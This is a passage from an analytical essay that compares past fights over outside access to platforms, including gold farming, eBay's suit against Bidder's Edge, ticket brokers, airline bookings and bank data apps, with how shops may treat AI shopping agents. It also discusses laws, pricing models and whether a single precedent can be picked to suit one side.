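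In the United States, a 2010 law gave consumers a right to their financial data but left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau took until October 2024 to finish its rule, which barred banks from charging for access. Banks sued the same day. In 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule, and that October a court stopped it from enforcing the old version in the meantime.

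In July 2025, JPMorgan used the gap to send price lists to the data companies that connect apps to its accounts. According to an internal memo reported by CNBC, these companies had made about 1.9 billion requests in June, and customers had started only 13% of them. Plaid, the best-known of these companies, accepted a pricing arrangement in September, and by November JPMorgan had deals with the companies behind more than 95% of the requests. By then, the two sides mostly disagreed about the price of access.

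### The precedents side by side

| | Who gave permission | Who bore the harm | Operator's first response | What settled it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold farming | Some customers, such as buyers of power-levelling | Players, through fraud and crowding | Bans | Nothing; official currency took some of the demand | More than 20 years, and still going |
| Bidder's Edge | eBay, for a time | eBay, if others had copied the crawler | A licence offer, then blocking | A court order, then a settlement | About 15 months from the suit |
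| Ticket brokers | Nobody | Fans | Purchase limits | A statute, which has not stopped the trade | Ten years since the Act |
| Airline bookings | Passengers | Airlines, though Ryanair could not prove $5,000 | Letters and lawsuits | Mostly licences | More than ten years for Ryanair |
| Bank apps | Account holders | Customers exposed to password theft | Blocking, then contracts | A statute in the EU; paid interfaces in the US | Nearly 20 years in the EU, about 25 in the US |

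### Matching a precedent to an agent

For an agent that earns money, such as one answering surveys through many accounts, gold farming is still the best guide. The platform has to link accounts that each look ordinary and catch them before the money is withdrawn. If legislators stepped in, as they did with ticket brokers, they might ban evading a platform's limits. That would avoid arguments about whether a person or an AI model did the work, but most platforms would wait years for the law and longer for the first cases. They may not need a new law, since prosecutors convicted Michael Smith, whose bots streamed AI-generated songs, under existing wire fraud law.

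The BOTS Act is also a useful comparison for some agents that spend money. A reseller who uses an agent to hold handbags in a cart at The RealReal resembles a ticket broker more than a shopper, because the profit comes from keeping scarce goods away from other buyers. Of the five earlier questions about agents, how much the agent burdens other users matters more here than whether it earns or spends.

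An ordinary shopping agent has more in common with an outside app that connects to a customer's bank account. In both cases the user hands over a login, the operator objects on security grounds, and the operator often runs a rival service. Bidder's Edge is a weaker match, since it copied eBay's listings into its own database and its users never asked it to log in to eBay for them. It is a better guide to price-watching agents, because many of them together could put a real load on a site.

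Bank customers, however, had a stronger case for access than shoppers do. Much of the data was about them, lawmakers had given them a right to it, and switching banks is a nuisance. A shopper whom eBay turns away can often buy the same camera elsewhere. Airlines are therefore the better guide where no law requires access. Their history suggests that platforms will license chosen partners and set conditions on what those partners show. eBay set similar conditions for AuctionRover in 1999.

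A US bill would put shops in a position closer to that of banks. The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the Senate by July 2026, would require the platforms it covers to admit authorised outside agents "on the same terms as a user", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The American banking dispute suggests that the argument would then be about the price of access.

How an operator charges also affects which agents people keep using. If a shop charged 1 cent per page, an agent that opened 30 pages to buy a pair of shoes would cost its user 30 cents. One that checked a listing every hour for a month would open 720 pages and cost $7.20. A commission on sales would instead charge for the shoe purchase but not for the hourly checks. A shop worried about server load should prefer the page fee, while one worried about lost advertising income has more reason to prefer the commission.

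### Can anyone pick a precedent to suit their side?

Amazon would choose Bidder's Edge as its precedent, and the makers of shopping agents would choose bank apps. In the Intel case, the Supreme Court of California warned about arguing from analogies, writing, "Metaphor is a two-edged sword." One dissenting judge had compared the company's email system to a car, a plot of land, a toothbrush, livestock and a mooring buoy, and the majority replied that the case was about communications equipment that someone had used to communicate.

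Listing a dispute's features before comparing it with others only partly answers the objection, because somebody still has to decide which features matter. One way to check a feature is to see whether it predicts the outcomes of known cases. User permission alone is a poor predictor of whether a service eventually gets access. Bank apps and some travel agencies had permission and got access, but power-levellers had it and never did, and Power Ventures lost in court even though its users had willingly shared their Facebook logins.

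A better rule is that operators make deals with outsiders who bring them customers they want. Travel agencies brought Ryanair passengers, Bidder's Edge could send eBay bidders and received two licence offers, and banks risked annoying account holders who liked the outsiders' apps. Power Ventures offered Facebook little, and gold farmers mostly caused complaints for publishers. The rule fits all these cases, but anyone proposing it already knows how they ended, and some rule was bound to fit so few cases. They are also the famous cases, because operators that quietly tolerated a scraper, or blocked it once and had no further trouble, left no lawsuit to study.

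The rule can at least be proved wrong. If outside agents brought Amazon large sales that it would not otherwise have made, and Amazon still kept all of them out for a decade, the banks and airlines would be the wrong comparison.
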